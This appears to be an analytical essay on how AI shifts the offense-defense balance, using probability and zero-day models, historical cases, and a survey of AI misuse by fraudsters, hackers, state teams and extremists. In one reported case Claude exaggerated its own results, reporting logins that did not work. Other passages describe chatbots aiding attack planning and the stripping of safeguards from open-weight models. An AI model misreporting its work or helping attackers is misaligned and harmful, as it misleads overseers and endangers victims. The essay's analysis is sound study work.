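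Amodei's point about ability and motive means that *p* may rise as access widens. Suppose the 10,000 people who can already carry out some attack are specialists, each with a one in 10 million chance of trying it in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt that year is then 0.1%. If AI gives the same ability to 990,000 members of the general public, each with a one in a million chance of trying it, the chance of at least one attempt rises to 63%. A hundredfold increase in the number of capable people has raised the expected number of attempts almost a thousandfold.

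Safeguards can have a similar selection effect. Bengio and colleagues note that many users of open-weight models lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. If the effort of removing safeguards deters 99% of ordinary users but only half of would-be attackers, the number of people with the dangerous capability falls by about 99%, while the number of attempts only halves.

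Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that few people may want to carry out an attack, even if AI makes them able to. Violent people are often disturbed and unpredictable, and they may not have the patience for a project that takes months, even with an AI system to guide them. A biological attack might also infect the attacker, and it is hard to aim at particular people. Amodei would bet against an attack happening immediately after one becomes widely possible. But he thinks it unwise to rely on attackers' lack of interest, because motives change, some terrorists plan for years, and it takes only one person who wants to kill as many people as possible.

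By the same arithmetic, efforts to reduce the number of people who want to attack, such as screening and deterrence, do the most good early, while few people have the capability. With 10,000 capable people, halving *p* halves the yearly chance of an attempt, from 1% to 0.5%. With a million, the chance falls from 63% to 39%. With 100 million, there are 50 attempts instead of 100, which helps little if a single success would be enough. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion from uncertainty about how large the apocalyptic residual would have to be for a new technology to cause devastation. The answer could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, and halving the residual covers only about a third of one, so Bostrom guesses that it would reduce Type-1 risk by just 5% or 10%.

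### Have small groups become more destructive?

If technology gives individuals more and more destructive power, the trend should already be visible. The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2018 reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that it is. People often warn that guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but Hanson writes that he has yet to see a data series showing this trend for any of them.

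Hanson cites two other skeptics. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. That seems too strong, since one man killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 with a bomb and guns, though an ancient arsonist might have matched him. Anders Sandberg's more careful analysis found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do. Sandberg's index of weapon lethality rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

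Cost per weapon is a reasonable measure for those who build and maintain weapons, but a thief doesn't pay for the scientists or the factory. People who download published AI models are closer to the thief's position, because they don't pay for the training.

Hanson's objection is strong against the claim that the trend is already under way. It is weaker against the claim that a discontinuity might come, which is all the hypothesis requires. In the "easy nukes" story, the data would have shown nothing unusual until the week of the discovery. The data may also contain no examples of a rare event. A catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year would have about a 60% chance of not happening in 50 years.

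Hanson also objects to reasoning from extreme cases, which may make for bad policy, just as hard cases are said to make bad law. Too little government control leads to disaster in some extreme scenarios and too much does in others, and it is hard to weigh these against each other. He thinks anyone looking for new advantages of stronger governance should look equally hard for new dangers from it.

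### Does the offense-defense balance ever change much?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) makes the broader historical case that major technological advances have rarely shifted the balance between attackers and defenders. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, but hackers have not overrun the world's computers, nor have defenders put an end to hacking, though someone told of the fall in advance might have predicted either. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without any noticeable change in the number of biological attacks or the damage they do. The share of the world's population killed in war each year has varied enormously since 1400 but shows almost no long-run trend, despite the arrival of tanks, aircraft and nuclear weapons. Tabarrok concludes that the burden of proof is on anyone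 who expects AI to change the offense-defense balance.

His tentative explanation is that most attackers are also defenders. An invading army has to hold what it conquers, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attacking easier also makes it harder for attackers to keep what they have, so it may not change the balance of power much.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replies that deaths in war don't measure the balance between offense and defense. When defenders have the advantage, wars may drag on and kill more people, as the First World War did. Territory might be a better measure, and over the very long run the most powerful states have come to control much more of it. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30% of the world's land.

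O'Keefe also argues that even if attack and defense balance out in the long run, that does little to help societies defeated while attackers have the advantage. History has many examples of one society conquering or wiping out another during such a period.

O'Keefe is writing about a conflict between humanity and an AI system, which might not need to defend itself against the weapons it uses because it has no body to poison. But the argument also applies to some human attackers. A terrorist who expects to die holds no territory and has nothing to protect, so Tabarrok's explanation for stability doesn't cover the apocalyptic residual. His explanation fits states best, and perhaps criminal gangs, who want to survive and profit.

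O'Keefe also sees an upward trend in the worst wars. No conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people worldwide, but several have in each century since. A reader offered another explanation, which O'Keefe accepted as a good point. The English Civil War may have killed 4.5% of the country's population, but it hardly affected the worldwide death rate because it was local. Modern wars involve much more of the world at once, so the worldwide death rate can rise even if wars are no deadlier for the countries that fight them.

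*A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* (2024) offers a better explanation for stability, which is that defenders adapt and spend more when they have more to lose. In the 1800s an assassin had to get close to an American president, but accurate rifles later made it possible to shoot from half a kilometer away. Many more presidents would have died if the Secret Service hadn't put them in armored cars and behind bulletproof glass. Similarly, if $10,000 of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will pay for any protection that works and costs less than the ships it would lose. The value of what an attacker can destroy is therefore an upper limit on the cost to the defender, and the actual cost is usually lower.

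This reasoning holds as long as an affordable defense exists and arrives in time. An armored car is practical for a president, who is a single target with a large budget, but nobody can give one to every shopper. Counts of attacks also leave out spending on protection, so the burden on defenders may be growing even when the number of successful attacks is flat.

None of these trends predicts the next change very well. Past attempts to forecast shifts in the offense-defense balance have often failed, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Predictions that AI will favor attackers and predictions of stability therefore call for equal caution.

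### Dynamite, bomb instructions and encryption

Earlier technologies have also given many more people dangerous abilities, and governments have responded in very different ways. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan discuss several cases and warn against treating extraordinary restrictions as the default response to a new technology.

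Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867. It gave miners and railroad builders a powerful explosive that was much safer to handle than nitroglycerin, but it gave small groups of militants the same power. Widespread terrorism followed, with anarchists and others bombing public places and officials in Europe and the United States. Dynamite was too useful for governments to abolish. Kapoor and Narayanan trace the growth of FBI surveillance to these attacks, and count it as a case in which people accepted more government power in response to a technology. Society survived dynamite, but only with more policing, which is roughly the trade-off Bostrom describes on a far larger scale.

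In the 1990s, instructions for making bombs spread on the internet. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any such information online. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped somebody commit a crime. The instructions remained widely available, and no wave of bombings on the scale of Oklahoma City followed in the United States. It is hard to know how many smaller attacks the instructions made possible. But most people evidently needed more than instructions to build a bomb, including materials, practical skill and, above all, a wish to kill.

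As encryption software spread, anyone could scramble messages so that outsiders couldn't read them. The American government feared that criminals would use the software to hide their communications from the police. It restricted exports, proposed built-in access for itself and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and decisions by the executive branch eventually undid these restrictions. Criminals do use encryption, both to hide their messages and to lock up victims' files for ransom. But online banking and shopping also depend on it, so continued restrictions would have left ordinary people more exposed to crime. Of the three cases, encryption best supports the symmetric view, because it protects far more people than it harms.

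One person can do only limited harm with any of these three technologies, though. A dynamite bomb can destroy a building, and encryption by itself can't kill anyone. Police, courts and engineers therefore had decades to learn from attacks that societies could survive. The precedents are a good guide to AI capabilities that do similarly limited damage per use, such as writing fraudulent emails. They are a much weaker guide to a capability that could kill millions of people the first time somebody used it successfully, because there would be no smaller disasters to learn from beforehand.

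## When attackers and defenders both gain the same tools, who benefits?

If attackers and defenders both become twice as capable, attackers can end up much better off or with nothing, depending on how much each side could do beforehand. Tabarrok's historical cases, in which the offense-defense balance rarely changed much, seem to suggest that equal gains cancel out, but Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, use simple models of armies and hackers to explain why they may not. They expect that in many kinds of conflict, growth on both sides will help attackers at first and defenders later.

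### How effort turns into success

A contest success function relates what each side invests in a conflict to how well the attack can expect to go. If *A* is the attacker's investment, *D* is the defender's and *S* is some measure of the attacker's success, then:

**E[S] = F(A, D)**

E[S] is the expected, or average, success. The investments could be dollars, soldiers or hours of work. Success could be the area of land captured, the number of records stolen, or whether the attack worked. Each kind of attack has its own function.

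Older definitions reduced the balance between attack and defense to a single number. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones would call the balance 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this assumes the ratio is the same at every level of spending, so that $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. But the ratio may change as spending grows. A country that can afford a wall along only half its border gets little protection from it, because invaders can go around. With twice the money it can close the border, and its protection much more than doubles. In 1940, German forces invaded France around the end of the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications that France had not extended along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might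 have done notably better.

Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore let the balance vary with the level of investment, and they measure it in two ways. The first holds the ratio of investments constant, for instance at one to one, and calculates how much success the attacker can expect. The second fixes a level of success and calculates how much the defender can outspend the attacker before the attacker falls short of it. Scaling is the change in either measure as investments grow. If attackers do better up to some level of investment and worse beyond it, the scaling is offensive-then-defensive.

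### Gaps first, saturation later

Suppose an invading army could cross a border at any of ten points, each with room for only one division to fight effectively. Defenders fight from cover, so each defending soldier cancels out two attackers. The defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they spread themselves evenly, while the attackers concentrate.

If each side has one division and the defenders spread theirs evenly across ten points, a tenth of a division defends each point. The attackers send their whole force to one point, lose a fifth of it, and get 0.8 divisions through. With two divisions on each side, 1.2 get through. With four, 0.8 get through, and with five, none do, because each point then has half a division, which can stop a full one.

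When both sides have few soldiers, the attackers benefit from gaps, places where they are strong and the defenders happen to be weak. Adding soldiers to both sides at first lets the attackers push more through these gaps. But a border has only so many points, and eventually the defenders can hold all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call these two effects gap exploitation and defensive saturation, and see both in the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies struggled even though their long disinformation campaign had made the German army spread itself over many possible landing sites. Much larger armies on both sides would have let the Germans defend every plausible beach more comfortably, while the Allies were already running out of room on one of their landing beaches.

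### Counting zero-days

Software has gaps too. An attacker who finds a vulnerability that the defender hasn't found holds a zero-day. Let *N* be the number of vulnerabilities in a piece of software, and measure *A* and *D* by how many of them each side's effort can be expected to find. The expected number of zero-days is:

**E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N**

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed *N*. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. If the two sides search independently, each flaw the attacker finds has that chance of being a zero-day. For software with 100 flaws, equal effort gives these results:

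| Effort on each side | Share of flaws the defender misses | Attacker's expected zero-days | Effort an attacker needs to expect one zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 | no effort is enough |

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. If each finds 10, they mostly find different ones, so the attacker can use about 9. If each finds 90, the defender also knows about most of the attacker's flaws, and the attacker can again use only about 9. The number of these usable flaws, or zero-days, is highest when each side finds 50. A new tool that doubles what each side finds from 10 to 20 therefore raises the number of zero-days from 9 to 16, while doubling it from 45 to 90 cuts the number from about 25 to 9.

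Whether a better search tool helps a defender depends on where that defender starts. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the theory to organizations that lag behind in defense, for which the low end of the curve is relevant. A large software company might be past the peak while a town council running its own old programs is well short of it. The same improvement for attackers and defenders would then make the company safer and the council less safe.

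In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) conclude that the short-term effect of automated vulnerability discovery is ambiguous. In the long term, it would clearly favor defenders if the tools could find a large majority of flaws, and find them faster than programmers introduce new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the security expert Bruce Schneier expects this to happen eventually.

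### Unfixed flaws and many attackers

The formula describes one attacker and defenders who fix everything they find. Neither fits a world of widespread access very well. The two extensions in this subsection are this reference's own, not Garfinkel and Dafoe's.

Suppose that defenders fix only a share *q* of the flaws they find, chosen at random. With equal effort *x*, the attacker finds *x* flaws, and the defenders have fixed a share *qx/N* of them. The expected number that the attacker can use is then:

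**x × (1 − qx/N)**

These are usable flaws and not all zero-days, because the defenders know about some of them. With 100 flaws, the numbers are:

| Effort on each side | Defenders fix all they find | They fix 80% | They fix 50% | They fix 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 | 43.8 |
| 90 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 | 69.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 | 75 |

The repair rate hardly matters at low effort, when the defenders have found little to repair, but at high effort it matters more than anything else. The curve peaks at an effort of *N*/2*q*, which is greater than *N* if *q* is below one half. So if defenders fix half or less of what they find, the attacker's position never gets worse as both sides improve, and the defensive phase never arrives. With a perfect search tool, both sides then have the same complete list of the defenders' weaknesses.

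The other extension increases the number of attackers. Suppose defenders have fixed 50 of the 100 flaws, and one attacker finds 10. On average, 5 of those still work. Now suppose ten attackers each find 10 independently. The chance that all ten miss a particular flaw is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so together they find about 65 flaws, of which about 33 still work. Society faces more than six times as many usable flaws, even though none of the ten is more skilled than the lone attacker.

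The number of defenders can grow too. If ten defenders each find 10 flaws independently and share the fixes, together they also cover about 65. With ten attackers and ten such defenders, the attackers have about 23 usable flaws, compared with 9 when there is one of each. With 30 of each, the number falls to 4. Widening access on both sides therefore makes the number of usable flaws rise and then fall, just as improving the tools does, provided that defenders share what they find and everyone installs the fixes.

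Sharing information is one of the defenders' advantages. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that nearly everyone has systems to defend while relatively few people attack, and that defenders routinely share what they discover, often automatically. Attackers who share their methods risk informing defenders too.

### Which way the assumptions err

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula makes four simplifying assumptions: attackers and defenders find flaws independently of each other, there are few enough flaws to find them all, no new flaws appear, and a flaw stops being a danger as soon as a defender finds it. Relaxing the first assumption helps defenders, and relaxing the others mostly helps attackers.

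If both sides tend to find the same flaws, fewer of the attacker's finds are zero-days. If they find flaws in exactly the same order, an attacker who matches the defender's effort finds no zero-days, however much effort both make. Lohn imagines a strong defensive AI system that finds a million weaknesses and a weak offensive one that finds a thousand. If both draw at random from a large pool, the attacker needs only one find outside the defender's million. If the stronger system finds everything the weaker one does, the attacker finds nothing the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that highly optimized tools may overlap more in the flaws they find than people, whose habits vary. Attackers and defenders who use the same widely available model might overlap even more, although an attacker could deliberately search where the usual tools do badly.

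Before today's AI tools, the overlap between the flaws attackers and defenders found seems to have been small. In a model described in Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*, it was 9% for young software and 0.8% for mature software. If these figures are the share of attackers' finds that defenders had also found, and if the two sides searched independently, defenders had found less than a tenth of the flaws and were far to the left of the peak.

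Assuming a small, finite number of flaws overstates defenders' prospects. With 10,000 flaws instead of 100, an effort of 100 on each side gives 99 zero-days, and the number keeps rising until each side can find 5,000. If defenders benefit only beyond that point, the benefit may come too late for anyone alive today. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005) reports Anderson's argument that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favors attackers, because finding one is much easier than finding all of them. It also cites work suggesting that testing large systems soon brings diminishing returns, so the last flaws may take far more effort to find than the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe tried versions of their model with correlated finds and with diminishing returns, and the basic rise and fall remained, though the peak may be a long way off.

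Programmers also keep writing new flaws. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models open vulnerabilities as a queue, which each one leaves when defenders fix it or attackers exploit it. In one example, AI makes both attackers and defenders four times as fast. The average length of the queue stays the same, but successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If only the attackers speed up, exploits rise to 13.23.

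The fourfold rise in exploits also depends on the assumption that new flaws join the queue four times as fast, at 20 per unit of time instead of 5. Each flaw leaves the queue after its first exploit, so 8.24 exploits per unit of time would have been impossible at the old rate. The example is a fair warning if AI leads people to write much more software with as many flaws per program as before. It is less relevant if AI helps both sides search existing software.

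*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models attackers who attract other attackers, so a flaw becomes more dangerous the longer it stays open. In its main model, the average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if defenders' discovery rate and spare repair capacity both exceed the rate at which attackers multiply. In the baseline case, attackers multiply at a rate of 0.15, defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and their spare repair capacity is 0.20. The average flaw then suffers 34 exploits. Doubling both sides' capabilities raises spare repair capacity to 1.20 and discovery to 0.50, but it raises the attackers' growth rate to 0.55. Attackers now multiply faster than defenders discover flaws, so the average becomes infinite. Most flaws still suffer a limited number of exploits, but the few that stay hidden for a long time attract enough to make the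 average infinite.

The attackers' growth rate is the rate at which they attract others (0.4) minus the rate at which they move on (0.25). The model doubles only the first, so the growth rate more than triples. With these numbers, once both sides are about 1.7 times as capable as in the baseline, attackers multiply faster than defenders discover flaws, and further equal improvement never reverses this. If discovery had started at 0.45, the defenders would have stayed ahead at every higher level of capability. Exponential growth in the number of attackers can't last, and Cosandal and colleagues also model attackers who lose interest in old flaws. Their more robust result may be that the slower of the two defensive steps limits the defense as a whole. Extra spending on the faster step helps little, and a fixed budget does the most good when it keeps the two in balance.

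The formula counts a flaw as harmless once a defender finds it, but somebody still has to write a patch, and every user has to install it. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modeled the race between patching and exploitation. If AI wrote both patches and exploits instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed after 100 days than without the technology, according to a summary by CSET, their research center at Georgetown University. Users who are slow to install patches would be at risk as soon as an exploit was written, even if a patch already existed. If users installed patches five times as fast, the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities would fall by about 25%. Repairs can also take unusually long. Yun and colleagues studied records of more than 4,000 vulnerabilities in open-source software and found that very long repair times were far more common than a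 simple random process would produce.

### Defenses that never saturate

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling. Full protection of any one point must stop nearly all attacks there. With enough investment, defenders must be able to fully protect every point. At some lower level of investment, attackers must be able to get well ahead of defenders at one or more points. Finally, the attack as a whole must achieve something if any point fails, and almost nothing if they all hold.

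Missile defense probably fails because defenders can't protect every point. Suppose *A* missiles approach a warship, which fires *D* interceptors and divides them evenly among the missiles. Each interceptor has a chance *P* of destroying its target, and each missile that survives has a chance *Q* of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is:

**E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)**

If interceptors work 80% of the time, every surviving missile hits, and the ship fires one interceptor at each missile, then 10 missiles produce 2 hits on average and 100 missiles produce 20. With two interceptors per missile, the averages are 0.4 and 4. Either way, ten times as many weapons on both sides means ten times as many hits. The defenders could escape this only by firing enough interceptors to block every path to the ship, but the interceptors would obstruct or destroy one another long before then. Garfinkel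 and Dafoe therefore expect growth in missile numbers to favor attackers at every scale. They think this kind of saturation is more plausible for defensive drones, which could hover around a target, coordinate their movements and deal with several attackers in turn, but they are far from certain.

The missile formula probably describes some everyday misuse better than the zero-day formula does. Defenders can't exhaust the supply of fraudulent emails, and a filter that stops 99.9% of them lets through 1,000 out of a million and 100,000 out of 100 million. Adding more copies of the same filter wouldn't help, but a better filter would change the formula itself. If AI raised the filter's success rate to 99.999%, only 1,000 of the 100 million emails would get through.

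Changes in quality are also harder to predict than changes in quantity. As Garfinkel and Dafoe explain, a new weapon usually requires new tactics, which both sides learn partly by trial and error. Most analysts before the First World War failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the advantage toward defenders. A change in quantity, such as more soldiers or more people searching the same code, doesn't change the form of the contest, so its effects are easier to model. AI brings both kinds of change, so a model of quantity alone can't determine the net effect.

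### One vaccine, a hundred hospitals

There are millions of defenders, and how well they are protected depends on how their separate efforts combine. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) contrasts two ways this can work. In a best-shot case, the largest single effort sets the level of protection for everyone. One laboratory that develops a vaccine can serve the whole world, even if every other laboratory fails (producing and delivering the doses is a separate problem). In a weakest-link case, the smallest effort sets the level. If a hundred hospitals share a network, and an intruder who enters one can reach them all, then every hospital must patch its systems.

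If ten laboratories each have a 20% chance of developing the vaccine within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. If a hundred hospitals each have a 99% chance of patching in time, the chance that all of them do is only 37%. If AI tools double each laboratory's chance to 40%, the chance of a vaccine rises above 99%. If they also halve each hospital's risk of failure, the chance that all the hospitals patch in time rises to 61%. Raising it to 90% would require cutting each hospital's risk of failure to about one in a thousand.

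Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the distinction to computer systems. In the weakest-link case, the participant with the least to gain from security relative to its cost determines how secure the system is. Adding participants with different costs makes such a system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with little incentive to protect it. Where the best effort counts, a larger group makes the system more reliable.

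Willingness to contribute follows the opposite pattern. When one success will serve everyone, each laboratory is tempted to wait for another to pay for it. A hospital has a strong reason to patch its own computers because no one else can make up for its neglect. Hirshleifer concluded that communities undersupply best-shot goods more severely than weakest-link ones, and experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this pattern of free-riding. Hospitals with unpatched computers may therefore mostly lack staff and money rather than motivation, and free access to a capable model does not provide staff or money.

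One person can find a software flaw and write the patch, but every user then has to install it. AI directly helps with finding flaws and writing patches. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* predicts that AI will favor defense in the long run but that the transition will be rough, because attackers can study a published patch to learn what flaw it corrects. Users are therefore in more danger after a patch is released until they install it. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* says that installing patches is already difficult for hospitals and public utilities, which have few resources and can't easily interrupt their work.

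The weakest-link comparison fits less well if the hospitals don't share a network, because a break-in at one harms only that one and the total damage is the sum of the damage at each. But Lohn notes that attackers can often choose their victims, and a gang that wants a ransom from any hospital will look for the one with the worst defenses. Whether the gang succeeds then depends on how well that hospital is protected, although this doesn't determine how many patients are harmed.

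Defenders also need more reliable tools than attackers do. A hospital's security software has to work without disrupting the hospital's systems. Lohn gives the example of a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that grounded airlines and disrupted businesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that AI tools have no standard methods of quality assurance, which makes it difficult for defenders to adopt them in critical sectors, while attackers don't face this constraint. If a tool fails one time in ten, an attacker can try again. Attackers and defenders who gain access to a model on the same day may therefore start benefiting from it months or years apart.

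### Is the balance too vague to measure?

Some researchers doubt that the offense-defense balance is a single thing. Lohn lists several meanings the phrase has had in computer security: how tempting it is to attack, how much each side has to spend, how much damage attacks do, how much one country can coerce another, and how inconvenient it is to stay safe. These can change in different directions. Cheap hacking might give a small country more influence over a large one and also make serious attacks less likely, by giving both countries a less violent outlet. These quantities are also hard to measure, and published estimates of what an offensive operation costs differ by a factor of a million. Lohn concludes that a single definition of the balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and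 Mallah, 2024) adds that a single AI system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another.

This is a good objection to sweeping statements such as "AI favors offense". It is much weaker against a claim that specifies one kind of attack, one measure of success and one measure of effort, as a contest success function requires. Lohn also argues that decision-makers most need to know whether and how AI will shift the balance, because they want to push it toward defense whichever side has the advantage today.

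Lohn's method can be used to study how AI might shift the balance between attackers and defenders without measuring the current balance. Lohn takes nine established arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do, and judges how AI would affect each. One of the defensive arguments is that attacks take time, which gives defenders a chance to notice them. AI that speeds up attacks would weaken this advantage, but perhaps not by much if one stage stayed slow, because the whole operation would have to wait for it. Lohn calls these judgments preliminary, and they don't add up to a total.

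Security data can also help show whether attackers or defenders are gaining. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* describes a framework by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain that sorts existing statistics into threats, vulnerabilities and consequences and tracks them over time, on the principle that trends matter more than exact values. A biased statistic can still show a trend if the bias stays constant, but it often doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a rise in recorded attacks may reflect better detection rather than more attacks.

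The zero-day formula suggests a more specific measure to track: the share of the flaws found by attackers that defenders had already found. If both sides search independently and with equal effort, attackers stop gaining from further growth once that share reaches one half. The total number of flaws found rises both before and after that peak, so it can't show which side of the peak a piece of software is on. Investigators can estimate the share from the flaws that attackers are known to have used, but the estimate will probably be too low, because an attack on a flaw that defenders have already fixed tends to fail and may leave nothing to investigate.

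## Who misuses AI, and how far does access make up for lack of skill?

The models of attack and defense above treat an attacker's effort as a single quantity, but attackers are limited by different things. A romance scammer usually knows what to write but can't write to enough people. A lone extremist may have plenty of time but not know how to build a weapon. The same chatbot can help the scammer a lot and the extremist very little. So far, AI has most clearly helped people whose crimes take place almost entirely on a computer.

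| Who | What they often lack | What AI can supply | What they still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | Labor, foreign languages | Messages, translation, false identities | Ways to collect and hide the money |
| Criminal hackers | Technical skill, labor | Code, advice, automated intrusions | Secrecy, victims who pay |
| Lone extremists | Knowledge, money, materials, helpers | Advice and planning | Materials, practical skill, persistence |
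| Organized armed groups | Specialists | Technical and tactical advice, software | Materials, practice, secrecy |
| State-backed teams | Enough skilled staff | Labor and speed | Secrecy, a use for what they steal |

### Fraudsters

Fraud takes a lot of labor. Someone who pretends to fall in love with a stranger has to keep up the conversation for weeks, often in a foreign language and while talking to many other victims. Suppose a scam center has 100 workers who each manage 20 conversations a month, and 1% of the targets lose $5,000. The center takes $100,000 a month. If a model drafts the messages and each worker can manage 200 conversations, the center takes $1 million a month, or $500,000 if the drafts are only half as persuasive. It also needs many more bank accounts to receive the money, and AI helps less with those.

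In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted a Cambodian network that used ChatGPT to run romance and investment scams and to impersonate the police, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI.

North Korean operatives who apply for remote jobs at American companies used to be short of both skill and labor. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Warns of AI-Powered Cybercrime in New Report* says they used Claude to write résumés, pass coding tests and then do the work, and allegedly sent their salaries home in breach of sanctions. Anthropic found that some of them could not write basic code or professional English without Claude. AI supplied most of the skill the job required, and Fortune 500 companies hired the operatives.

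The growth rate of AI-assisted fraud is much harder to determine. Bengio and colleagues found that scams, fraud and blackmail using AI-generated content are well documented, but systematic data on how common and serious they are remain limited. Crime statistics can't easily fill this gap because they record victims' losses, and victims seldom know whether a person or a model wrote the messages. Reported losses can also rise because more victims come forward or criminals find easier ways to move money.

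### Criminal hackers

In the best-known criminal case of 2025, a hacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals, emergency services and government agencies. The hacker threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The thefts succeeded, but the demands don't show how much the hacker received. Claude found vulnerable systems, picked out the most valuable files, and studied the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand. TechRepublic quotes Anthropic's judgment that such attacks would otherwise have needed a team.

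Another criminal, with limited coding skills, used Claude to write several kinds of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and offered them for sale at $400 to $1,200 each. Anthropic concluded that this person depended on AI to produce working malware. The seller could then pass the ransomware on to buyers with even less skill.

Beyond these single cases, Anthropic has looked for patterns in 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, or how well they organize AI systems to carry out a whole operation, rather than in technical skill. The accounts are not a random sample, because Anthropic included only the banned accounts it had enough detail to assess thoroughly, as Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off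 advanced cyberattacks* reports. That probably leaves out many people who tried something once, failed and gave up.

Criminals may also be getting access to flaws that only experts used to find. RUSI cites a Google report from May 2026 about criminals who were preparing to attack many victims at once with a zero-day exploit. Google had high confidence that the criminals had used AI to develop the exploit.

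### State-backed teams

Governments can already hire good hackers, but only a limited number. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believes the Chinese government sponsors had used Claude Code to try to hack about 30 organizations. Claude mainly added labor, doing 80% to 90% of the work while people stepped in at a few decision points. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its results, for example by reporting login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check what it reported.

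An earlier group with links to China used Claude for nine months to target critical infrastructure in Vietnam. TechRepublic reports that the group is thought to have broken into telecom companies, government databases and agricultural systems. The group used Claude at nearly every stage, but that doesn't show it would have failed without Claude. It may already have been capable of the work and used Claude to do it faster.

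By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that AI had removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals, according to CyberScoop. The same report covers a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits. States still have other advantages, because they can wait years for an opportunity, protect their hackers from arrest, and use secrets that a criminal could not sell.

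### Lone extremists

People who plan violence alone have a motive but little else, and investigators have mostly tested whether chatbots will advise them. The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026) reports that researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning attacks, and that eight of the ten chatbots they tried helped in more than half of their responses. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*.

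Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-supported organization, got a more reassuring result for closed models. It tested 162 models and found that the most popular closed ones consistently refused to help with weapons or attack planning, while modified open-weight models refused far less often, according to Head Topics' *UN Group Warns Governments on AI Radicalization Risk*. Yet in the pilot of the group's benchmark, almost a third of responses gave a would-be terrorist meaningful help, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test* reports. The tests used different models and requests, and a tester who keeps trying after a refusal will get further than one who stops.

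These figures show what chatbots will say, but they don't measure uplift, and some of the information, such as the location of a public building, is on any map. The simplest attacks need very little expertise, so a chatbot may do more to encourage an attacker than to inform one. British police arrested a 13-year-old who had allegedly planned to attack a local school and had spent hours asking chatbots about mass shootings. The arrest came before any attack, and nobody can tell from the chatbot logs alone whether the boy would have gone ahead without the chatbots.

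Extremists also help each other use AI. Researchers quoted by DW found them sharing prompts on the messaging app Telegram and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

### Organized armed groups

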